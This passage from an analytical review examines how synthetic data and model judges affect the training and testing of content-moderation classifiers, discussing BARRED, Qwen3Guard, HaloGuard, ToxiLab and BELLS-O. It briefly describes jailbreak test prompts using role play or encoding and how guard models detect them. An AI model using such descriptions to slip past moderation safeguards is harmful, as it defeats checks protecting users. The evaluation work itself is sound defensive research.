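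The comparison with prompted GPT-5-mini is much closer. The fine-tuned model leads by about three dialogues on repetition and about two plans, and has no lead on privacy. Only its lead on health advice, 32 of 200 answers, is clearly larger than sampling error. Part of that gap comes from GPT-5-mini's poor result, since GPT-4.1 reached 0.85 with a prompt, and the remaining lead of eight answers could be chance. The claim that fine-tuned models consistently beat the best prompted ones therefore goes too far, but a small, cheap model that matches them is still useful.

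Most of the test items are also Mazza and Levi's own additions. The original benchmark had only 34 cases for repetition and 22 for privacy, and they added 124 and 90 more that people had labelled. For plans, an annotator introduced faults into 82 valid plans to create the invalid half. The health test is more independent, because both its texts and its labels come from an existing collection. (The two researchers work for Plurai, which sells models trained this way. They have published their code and data.)

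On synthetic tests, whose labels a person had verified, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.93, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, higher than on the human-curated tests for every task except repetition. On health advice, prompted GPT-5-mini scored 0.73 on the human-curated test and 0.94 on the synthetic one, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 and 0.97. Neither was trained on BARRED's examples, so the synthetic health texts were probably clearer than the real ones, and 0.99 is a poor guide to how well the classifier would do in use.

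### Did the debate make the difference?

Mazza and Levi compared the debate with no checking and with self-refinement, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own example.

| Checking method | Human-curated test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-refinement | 0.53 | 0.65 |

They don't say which task or model this was. The pair 0.85 and 0.99 doesn't match any fine-tuned model in their main results, or any model's average over the four tasks. The closest is Qwen2.5-14B on health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98. It could also be the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which they fine-tuned but left out of the main results.

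The 27-point gap between debate and no checking would be well beyond sampling error on any of the four tests. If the model was Qwen2.5-14B on health advice, its untuned version scored 0.60 with a prompt, so training on 1,000 unchecked examples did not help. Self-refinement and no checking differ by only five points, or at most ten test items, and the difference disappears on the synthetic test. That difference is too small to show that self-refinement makes labels worse, but there is no sign that it helps.

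The drop is surprisingly large for random label errors. In the plan task, Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates, and in a little over 30% the judges disagreed at some point or agreed on a label other than the requested one. If the rate was similar here, most first drafts had correct labels, and a fine-tuned model should tolerate the remaining errors. Those errors may have been concentrated in one label or one kind of text. The ablation results also don't include the spread across repeated runs, so one bad training run could explain part of the gap.

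Mazza and Levi think self-refinement failed because a model without an opponent tends to confirm its first judgement. That is plausible, but the debate also differs from self-refinement in using two judges with different instructions and discarding examples that keep failing. Two independent votes with no argument might do as well, but Mazza and Levi didn't test that.

BARRED's debate also has no agent assigned to argue against the requested label. In the vaccine exchange described earlier, one judge changed its vote partly because "both other agents" disagreed with it, but one of those agents was the advocate, which would have defended the requested label whatever it was. Research on debate usually calls an arrangement with one advocate "consultancy" and treats it as the weaker method. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on consultancy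 in code, logic and maths, but only when the judge was capable enough. Adding an advocate for the opposite label might therefore improve BARRED.

### When judges share a mistake

All of BARRED's judges are copies of GPT-5-mini, so they may agree on a wrong reading of the policy. Consistent errors like this do the most harm in training. A strict judge and a lenient one will differ on how broadly to apply a rule, but they probably share assumptions about what its words mean.

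Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much agreement between model judges is worth. Their judges chose the better of two answers, a different task from moderation, and the researchers compared the choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

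independent judges. Ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Judges built on different companies' models can still make many of the same mistakes. On a safety data set, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Two judges with that accuracy would both be wrong on about 8% of examples if their errors were independent, but on about 21% with a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels.

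Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak judges added independent evidence but did not always improve the verdicts. On the safety data, adding five open-weight judges to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%. On a general data set, the mixed group reached 91.5%, while the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

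BARRED's results on human-curated tests are the best reply to this objection. A model trained on labels from copies of GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 87% to 96% of the test items, which couldn't have happened if the copies had badly misread the rules. The health result is especially reassuring because the fine-tuned model agreed with the existing labels more often than prompted GPT-5-mini did, so it wasn't just copying GPT-5-mini's verdicts. But GPT-4.1-nano had already scored 0.80 before fine-tuning, so some of that agreement came from the smaller model. A developer with a new policy still needs some labels from the people who wrote it, because copies of a model can agree on a wrong label.

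### Consensus can remove the hardest cases

The human-curated tests answer the second objection, that filtering for agreement removes the truly ambiguous cases, less well. Each test item has one correct label, so the tests don't measure how a classifier handles texts whose labels people dispute.

Mazza and Levi's printed examples give some reason to worry that rewriting removes what makes a boundary case hard to label. The rewritten dialogue about bets omits the question that divided the judges. An answer about conjunctivitis originally described the discharge typical of each type. One judge's verdict was that readers could use this to diagnose themselves, the other's was that it contained no advice, and neither verdict changed. The rewrite kept only the names of the types and the affected part of the eye, which made the example much easier. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show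 how often this happens.

Dropping ambiguous boundary cases keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but the classifier will still receive similar real texts and label them with apparent confidence.

### A third label

Developers can keep ambiguous texts by giving them a separate label. The annotators for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set, could choose "Needs Caution" if they were unsure or lacked the context to decide. All of the paper's experiments treated these texts as safe, as the permissive version of Aegis-Guard does. *AEGIS* (2024), the predecessor of *Aegis2.0*, included guard models that predict a cautionary label, so an application can warn about a text instead of blocking it.

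Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team found such texts without asking people to label them. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. This made one model in each pair strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and the team marked a text "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

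The report contradicts itself about the effect of extra safe examples. It first says that they make a model more permissive, then says that the strict model was the one that had them. The first statement fits the training rule described earlier, so the team probably swapped the two descriptions.

The table shows what the third label did to F1, as a percentage, for the 4-billion-parameter model on four collections of prompts.

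| Labels | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe only | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| "Controversial" counted as unsafe | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| "Controversial" counted as safe | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 84.5 |

Counting controversial texts as safe raised scores by about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation but lowered the Aegis score by almost eleven. These benchmarks follow different policies, so no fixed line between safe and unsafe can suit them all. The choice also affects comparisons between models. HaloGuard's comparison gives Qwen3Guard an average of 86.2, which matches the 8-billion-parameter version's average under the strict setting. With the better setting for each benchmark, the average is 90.0, close to the smaller HaloGuard's 90.9.

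A third label created this way works much like two thresholds on one score. Moving the threshold of the two-label model might have given some of the same gains, but the Qwen team didn't test this comparison. A developer needs labelled examples from the application to know which setting to use.

"Controversial" here means that a model's verdict depends on its training mix, which may not match what people find controversial. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can label texts with high confidence even when people disagree about them. A system that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers could therefore miss satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language.

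### Keeping the disagreement

Research on annotators mostly recommends recording disagreement instead of resolving it by majority vote. Markov and colleagues note that a majority vote can silence minority views, and that disagreement about texts by or about marginalised groups may be a meaningful signal. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark for images and text, trains annotators to apply the same criteria but lets them disagree on ambiguous cases and mark a case as underdetermined if the available evidence doesn't settle it.

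A soft label gives the share of annotators who chose each verdict, so a classifier can learn from their disagreement. If two of three annotators call a text violating, its target score is 0.67 instead of 1. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three methods on posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive: majority labels, soft labels and a model with a separate output for each annotator. None made the model accurate on these posts. Only calibration improved, meaning the model's scores better reflected how uncertain the answer was.

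That improvement is still useful, because an application can send uncertain posts to a person. Greater accuracy may not have been possible, since the labels treated as correct were unreliable. When two annotators chose different labels for a post, they highlighted substantially the same words as evidence 73.1% of the time. They had apparently noticed the same thing and disagreed about how bad it was, so more careful reading wouldn't have made them agree.

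Discussion can help when annotators disagree because the policy is unclear. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 31 random posts and resolved 21 of them by talking, which also led to clearer guidelines. A third annotator decided the other ten. BARRED's failed debates could also help clarify the policy if the system kept them. A developer could correct the obvious generator errors and take the rest, like the question about opposites, to the people who wrote the policy.

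Before relying on debates to find open questions, a developer should check that the judges disagree about the same texts as people do. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a suitable test on a hate-speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. The test marks the quarter of texts with the widest spread of ratings as disputed, then measures how well disagreement between models identifies those texts. A developer could run the same test with a few hundred examples and several raters from the company's policy team.

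## When does synthetic data mislead, in training or in testing?

Even with correct labels, synthetic texts can make a classifier worse if they differ from real texts in ways the classifier learns. They can also make a weak classifier look strong if its developer tests it on texts from the same generator that produced its training data.

### Good and bad results at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues had both a success and a failure with synthetic training data in 2022. Early versions of their classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high hate score. To correct this, they wrote templates such as "X is selfish". The sentence was hateful if X was a demographic group and harmless if X was an object, such as a black blanket. They added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 labelled texts from public sources. On OpenAI's own traffic, the AUPR for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

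In another experiment, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many texts as their labelled training set contained, mixed them in, and got a worse classifier. This set differed from the curated template examples in three ways. First, the word that replaces X in a template settles the label, whereas the larger set took its labels from the prompts, so a harmless text was labelled a violation if the prompt had asked for one. Second, the generated texts outnumbered the labelled ones. Third, OpenAI had plenty of good labels by then, so noisy ones had little to add. Markov and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found noisy data useful because those studies had only a handful of labels. All three differences favour the curated examples, so the two results can't show which one mattered most.

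The curated examples didn't help in every category either. The table gives the AUPR on OpenAI's traffic for five of the eight categories, averaged over three training runs.

| Category | Public data | Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | Plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
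| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts raised the scores for seven of the eight categories, but the score for graphic violence fell by almost half. The labelled real texts raised all eight scores. They raised the score for hateful content by more than twice as much as the synthetic texts did, even though they were added last, when gains are usually harder to get.

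Markov and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier with 100,000 unlabelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. They trained these versions to represent public texts and OpenAI's texts in similar ways, so that what the classifier learned from one would carry over to the other. Adding synthetic examples to these versions barely changed the mean AUPR over the eight categories, from 0.532 to 0.533, whereas in ordinary training it raised the mean from 0.385 to 0.458. A developer with plenty of unlabelled traffic may therefore be able to get much of the same benefit without generating synthetic examples.

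### Filtering can remove the useful examples

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, tested synthetic data on six toxicity data sets. For each data set, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3 Curie, one on the toxic texts and one on the harmless texts, and generated about 40,000 texts with each copy. They then used a classifier trained on the real data to remove every text that it labeled differently than intended or with less than 70% confidence.

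The table shows how many toxic texts survived, followed by the best macro F1 (as a percentage) with each kind of training data.

| Data set | Toxic texts kept | Real data only | All synthetic texts added | Toxic texts added for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4% | 92.6 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Founta | 13% | 81.9 | 80.7 | 72.0 |
| HatEval | 55% | 49.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| Stormfront | 57% | 83.6 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
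| GermEval (German) | 13% | 81.3 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Patronising language | 23% | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

In Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's experiments, synthetic data helped only with patronising language, by about two points at best. They did not test the differences for significance, so even that gain is uncertain.

They suspect that GPT-3's safeguards kept it from writing new kinds of hate, while patronising remarks were mild enough to get through. But the share of texts kept doesn't fit this explanation well. 57% of the toxic texts generated for Stormfront, a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum, were kept, compared with 23% of the patronising ones.

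The filter may be part of the problem, because it keeps only texts that a classifier trained on the real data gets right with some confidence. That removes mislabelled texts, but also correctly labelled texts that the classifier misjudges, which are the adversarial examples a developer most wants. The filter also skewed the balance of labels. The Davidson data set is mostly toxic, but the filtered texts for it contained 41,790 harmless examples and 1,521 toxic ones.

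Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz report other faults in their experiments. For instance, 75 of the 609 German test texts were also in the training data, and some classifiers gave every text the same label. The overall lack of improvement is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure. An earlier study with GPT-2 found clear gains on the four English hate-speech sets, such as a rise in F1 from 68.8 to 75.4 on Founta. But Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz reached 81.9 on Founta with real data alone, so they had less room to improve.

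Training classifiers only on synthetic texts lowered macro F1 from 92.4 to 45.7 on Davidson and raised it from 65.9 to 75.9 on Founta, though the Founta difference wasn't significant. The comparison favoured the synthetic data because the generator had learned from the whole training split, including the texts used to score the classifiers. A classifier trained on real data never saw the texts used to score it.

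### Real messages and invented ones

*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), a study of cyberbullying, lets us separate the effect of synthetic labels from that of synthetic text. The researchers wanted a classifier small enough to run on children's phones. Their real data came from WhatsApp chats in which pupils had role-played bullying. They trained BERT on real or generated messages and tested it on 439 real ones, of which 30.3% were harmful. Each row of the table averages at least 50 training runs.

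| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages, human labels | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Real messages, Llama's labels | 79.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama's messages, same amount | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama's messages, twice the amount | 75.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o's messages, same amount | 70.2% | 45.1% |
| Grok's messages, same amount | 52.2% | 51.6% |

Using Llama's labels on real messages lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and using Llama's messages as well lowered it by another 5.7. The synthetic messages reduced accuracy more than the synthetic labels here, so a developer with unlabelled real messages would do better to have a model label them than to generate new ones.

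Kazemi and colleagues describe 75.8% accuracy as close to 81.5%, which is generous. A classifier that called every message harmless would get 69.7%, so the model trained on twice the normal amount of synthetic data improved on that baseline by only about half as much as the 81.5% model did. Its macro F1 was 67.0%, no better than the 67.7% that BERT reached with a fifth of the real data, or about 260 messages.

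BERT learned almost nothing from GPT-4o's messages, even though GPT-4o was the best of the three models at classifying the real messages, with an accuracy of 83.1%. Evidently, a model that recognises bullying well isn't necessarily good at writing realistic examples of it. Repeating the harmful messages to balance the labels raised the macro F1 only to 53.6%, so label imbalance explains at most part of the poor result.

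### Too clean, too similar or too polite

Generated texts often have better grammar and state their purpose more openly than real ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes this as a common weakness of synthetic moderation data, and adds that models tend to write longer texts than the developer asked for. Translation similarly turns short, slangy requests into polished sentences. If all the violations in the training data are polished, a misspelt four-word threat looks unlike any of them.

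A lack of variety is harder to notice, because each text can look fine on its own. *ToxiLab* (2024), a study of open models as generators of harmful text, found that their output was often repetitive and blunt. A classifier trained on data that included such text flagged "That's a killer move in chess!" and missed a sarcastic threat. One would expect both mistakes from training on obvious violations, but the study didn't test whether the generated texts caused them.

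Some models also refuse to write harmful text. In *ToxiLab*, at least 85% of the hate speech requested from Mistral and Vicuna was usable, but at most 30% from Falcon and at most 10% from Llama 2 and Bloom. Gemma refused altogether. For political content, at least 50% was usable from every model. A developer who requests equal amounts of each kind of violation and discards the refusals could therefore end up with plenty of political attacks and hardly any hate speech. Refusals can also skew the balance between languages. HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of their harmful texts in each language because the translating model refused.

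Softened text is worse than an outright refusal, because it can enter the training data labeled as a violation. One model in *ToxiLab* wrote, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." The survey by Kath and colleagues describes a related problem, in which models explaining why a text was toxic left out the offensive words that a classifier needed to learn.

Automated checks for translations that soften a harmful request can reject accurate ones. HaloGuard's developers used a second model for this check. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations, although manual review and another automated check found them accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

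Fine-tuning a generator on real violations makes it less likely to refuse to write them, but can also make it copy them. In *ToxiLab*, a fine-tuned Mistral model sometimes repeated "You are a fool" within one text, or produced "Get out of my sight" repeatedly across different texts. The table shows the F1 of a small classifier trained with output from different versions of Mistral.

| Generator | Hate | Sexual content | Self-harm |
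|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.560 |
| Fine-tuned on that category only, five passes | 0.590 | 0.755 | – |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture, one pass | 0.586 | 0.782 | 0.593 |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture, five passes | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.541 |

The mixture contained hate, violence and sexual content but no self-harm. More passes through it improved results for hate and sexual content but worsened them for self-harm, which is a sign of overfitting. The paper also reports a decline after too many passes through a single category, but its scores for hate and sexual content were both highest after five passes. These scores compare generators, so they don't show how much any generator improves on using real data alone.

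### Stereotypes in the generated text

A model prompted for hate speech may repeat the same insults about the same few groups. A group's name then becomes a clue to the label, as in the web data that ToxiGen was designed to balance. A classifier trained on this data may also miss abuse of groups that the data underrepresents.

There is little direct evidence of this in moderation data. Kath and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which four chatbots wrote biased and bullying text about different groups. The chatbots differed in what they refused to write, and the sentiment of their texts was skewed. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had people inspect generated texts for amplified bias.

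Markov and colleagues' templates may have left some bias in place. Completing "X is selfish" with both groups and objects teaches the classifier that "selfish" alone doesn't make a sentence hateful, but every sentence about a group in that template is hateful. Unless other templates supplied harmless sentences about the same groups, a group's name would still predict the label. Markov and colleagues report that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score afterwards. They blame bias in text from the internet, which is probably the main cause, but templates with harmless remarks about gay people would have addressed the problem more directly.

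### Testing on the generator's own texts

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot can give forbidden medical advice in ten equally common ways, but the generator writes examples of only six. After training on those examples, the classifier catches 95% of violations of those six kinds and 40% of the other four. Its recall is 95% on a test set from the same generator, but 73% on real replies. A larger test set from that generator would make the 95% estimate more precise but no closer to 73%.

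A generator that misapplies the policy can also put the same error into both the training and test sets. If it treats every quotation from a leaflet as advice, as the mistaken labeller did in the earlier example, the test counts the classifier's false alarms on those quotations as correct.

Kazemi and colleagues saw this kind of gap in their own experiment, where classifiers often scored above 90% on synthetic validation messages but usually below 83% on real ones. BARRED's classifiers also mostly did better on synthetic tests than on human-curated ones. Fence avoided the problem by testing only on real queries.

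A test can be too easy even for classifiers that never trained on the generator's texts. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025), existing moderation models averaged a macro F1 of 0.92 on GPT-HateCheck, a set of hate-speech tests written by GPT. The researchers then trained SafePhi, a model they had already fine-tuned on human-labelled data, on a tenth of GPT-HateCheck. It matched the existing models on the rest, so a small sample was evidently enough to learn the test's patterns.

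The same models did worse on most other tests, as these macro F1 scores show.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation model | SafePhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| SafePhi's own test split | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| OLID | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| OffensiveLang | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The results of Machlovi and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that moderation models probably overfit to synthetic data. OffensiveLang is also synthetic, by their own account, and it was about as hard for the models as the tweets were. SafePhi fell from 0.89 on its own test split to 0.52 on OLID, although the researchers had fine-tuned it only on human-labelled texts. A classifier does better on the sources it was trained on, whether people or models wrote them.

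Some of the low scores may also come from bad labels or different policies. For example, human annotators labelled "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as unsafe. GPT-HateCheck looks easy, but the gap between 0.92 and the scores on tweets doesn't accurately measure how much synthetic tests overstate a classifier's performance.

### Hiding the generator's style

The style of synthetic test prompts can favour models related to the one that generated them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for screening a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Its main test of input moderation had 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. People wrote some of the harmful prompts, others came from existing collections, and an uncensored Mistral model generated 380. In the first run, ministral-3b, a small Mistral model, came first by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of the harmful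 prompts.

Waibl and colleagues suspected that Ministral-3b was recognising the style of its relative, Mistral. To remove that style, they trained another model to turn Mistral's paraphrases of human-written texts back into something like the originals, then used it to rewrite the 380 prompts. Ministral-3b's overall detection rate fell three points, to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Three points across all 1,100 prompts is about 33 fewer detections, so its detection rate on the rewritten prompts must have fallen by roughly nine points.

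After the rewriting, synthetic prompts were still easier than the others for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points, but the Mistral models no longer had an unusual advantage. In a separate test of chatbot replies, all written by the Mistral generator and then paraphrased, ministral-3b again had the highest detection rate, at 96.1%. Its lead over the next four systems wasn't significant, and it also flagged 6.9% of the harmless replies, so it may just flag more replies overall.

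BELLS-O excludes borderline content from its moderation tests by design. This avoids disputed labels and allows a fair comparison on clear cases, but developers can't use the benchmark to judge performance near the policy's boundary. One leading system, Qwen3Guard, flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but they were all plainly harmless, so the result is little evidence of how it handles hard negatives. Even for plainly harmless prompts, zero mistakes in 300 is consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 1%, which would make many flags wrong when violations are rare.

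### When developers correct the test

Public benchmarks have their own labelling errors. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with a benchmark's label. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be labelling errors, 648 to be real mistakes by the classifier and 41 to be unclear. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to labelling errors, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Those shares imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

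Several of the printed examples of mislabeling are convincing. The benchmarks had marked as harmful requests for a joke about men, a plan for world domination and 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". With corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

The developers have an interest in this result, since every error they assign to the benchmark raises HaloGuard's score. They did count nearly all the false alarms as HaloGuard's mistakes, which makes the review more credible. But they judged each case by HaloGuard's policy, which also shaped its training data, so they may have counted some labels as errors when the benchmark just had a stricter policy, for example on jokes.

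Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the score. Suppose a benchmark has wrong labels on 100 of its 1,000 prompts. A classifier matches the benchmark's labels on 900 prompts, including 50 with wrong labels, so it scores 90%. If the developer reviews the 100 disagreements and corrects the other 50 wrong labels, the score rises to 95%. Reviewing all 1,000 prompts would also reveal that 50 apparent successes were mistakes, bringing the score back to 90%. HaloGuard's report calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the developers reviewed only part of the failures, but this reasoning ignores wrong labels that the classifier agreed with. Independent reviewers could avoid both problems by relabelling a random sample without seeing the classifier's verdicts and applying the same corrections to every model in the comparison.

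### Checks that catch these problems

The most important check is a test set of real texts, put aside before anyone generates training data. None of these texts should serve as seeds, and the developer should search the training data for copies and close paraphrases of them. Grading the texts by difficulty also helps, for example by how often annotators agreed on them. The current classifier's score is a poor measure of difficulty, because grading by it would automatically put that classifier's mistakes in the hard group.

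Synthetic boundary cases can make a classifier better on hard texts but worse overall. Suppose they raise accuracy on hard texts by ten percentage points and lower it on easy ones by one. If 2% of the traffic is hard, the new classifier makes more mistakes in total. A test made up entirely of hard cases would show only the improvement, while separate results for easy and hard texts can reveal the loss.

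If real texts are too scarce to cover every rule, a developer can add synthetic tests from a different generator than the one that wrote the training data, preferably one from another company. If the classifier scores much higher on tests from the training generator, it has probably learned something about that generator's style. Similar scores are less informative, because models from different companies can omit the same kinds of violation.

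Repeated training runs show whether an improvement is larger than chance variation. In Kazemi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with real data had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. If two methods both vary this much, the difference between their average accuracies over five runs each is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way, which is more than many of the gains researchers report for synthetic data. With 50 runs each, the uncertainty falls to about half a point.

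A poor classifier can also have a small spread between runs. The classifiers trained on GPT-4o's messages varied by only 0.9 points, probably because they called nearly every message harmless. Retraining the model more times also doesn't make up for a small test set. With 439 messages, an accuracy of 81.5% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. BELLS-O's moderation results are also averages of five runs, but those runs repeat the test on finished models, so they don't measure how much training varies.

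Finally, misses and false alarms need separate scores. In BELLS-O's jailbreak tests, a detector called Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, many of which used the same role play or encoding as an attack. One of those tests started from 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. With that mix and those error rates, the detector's F1 would be high, at 0.91, even though it flags most harmless requests of this kind. It would be more useful to report the false-positive rate on ordinary texts, the false-positive rate on hard negatives, and recall for each kind of violation.
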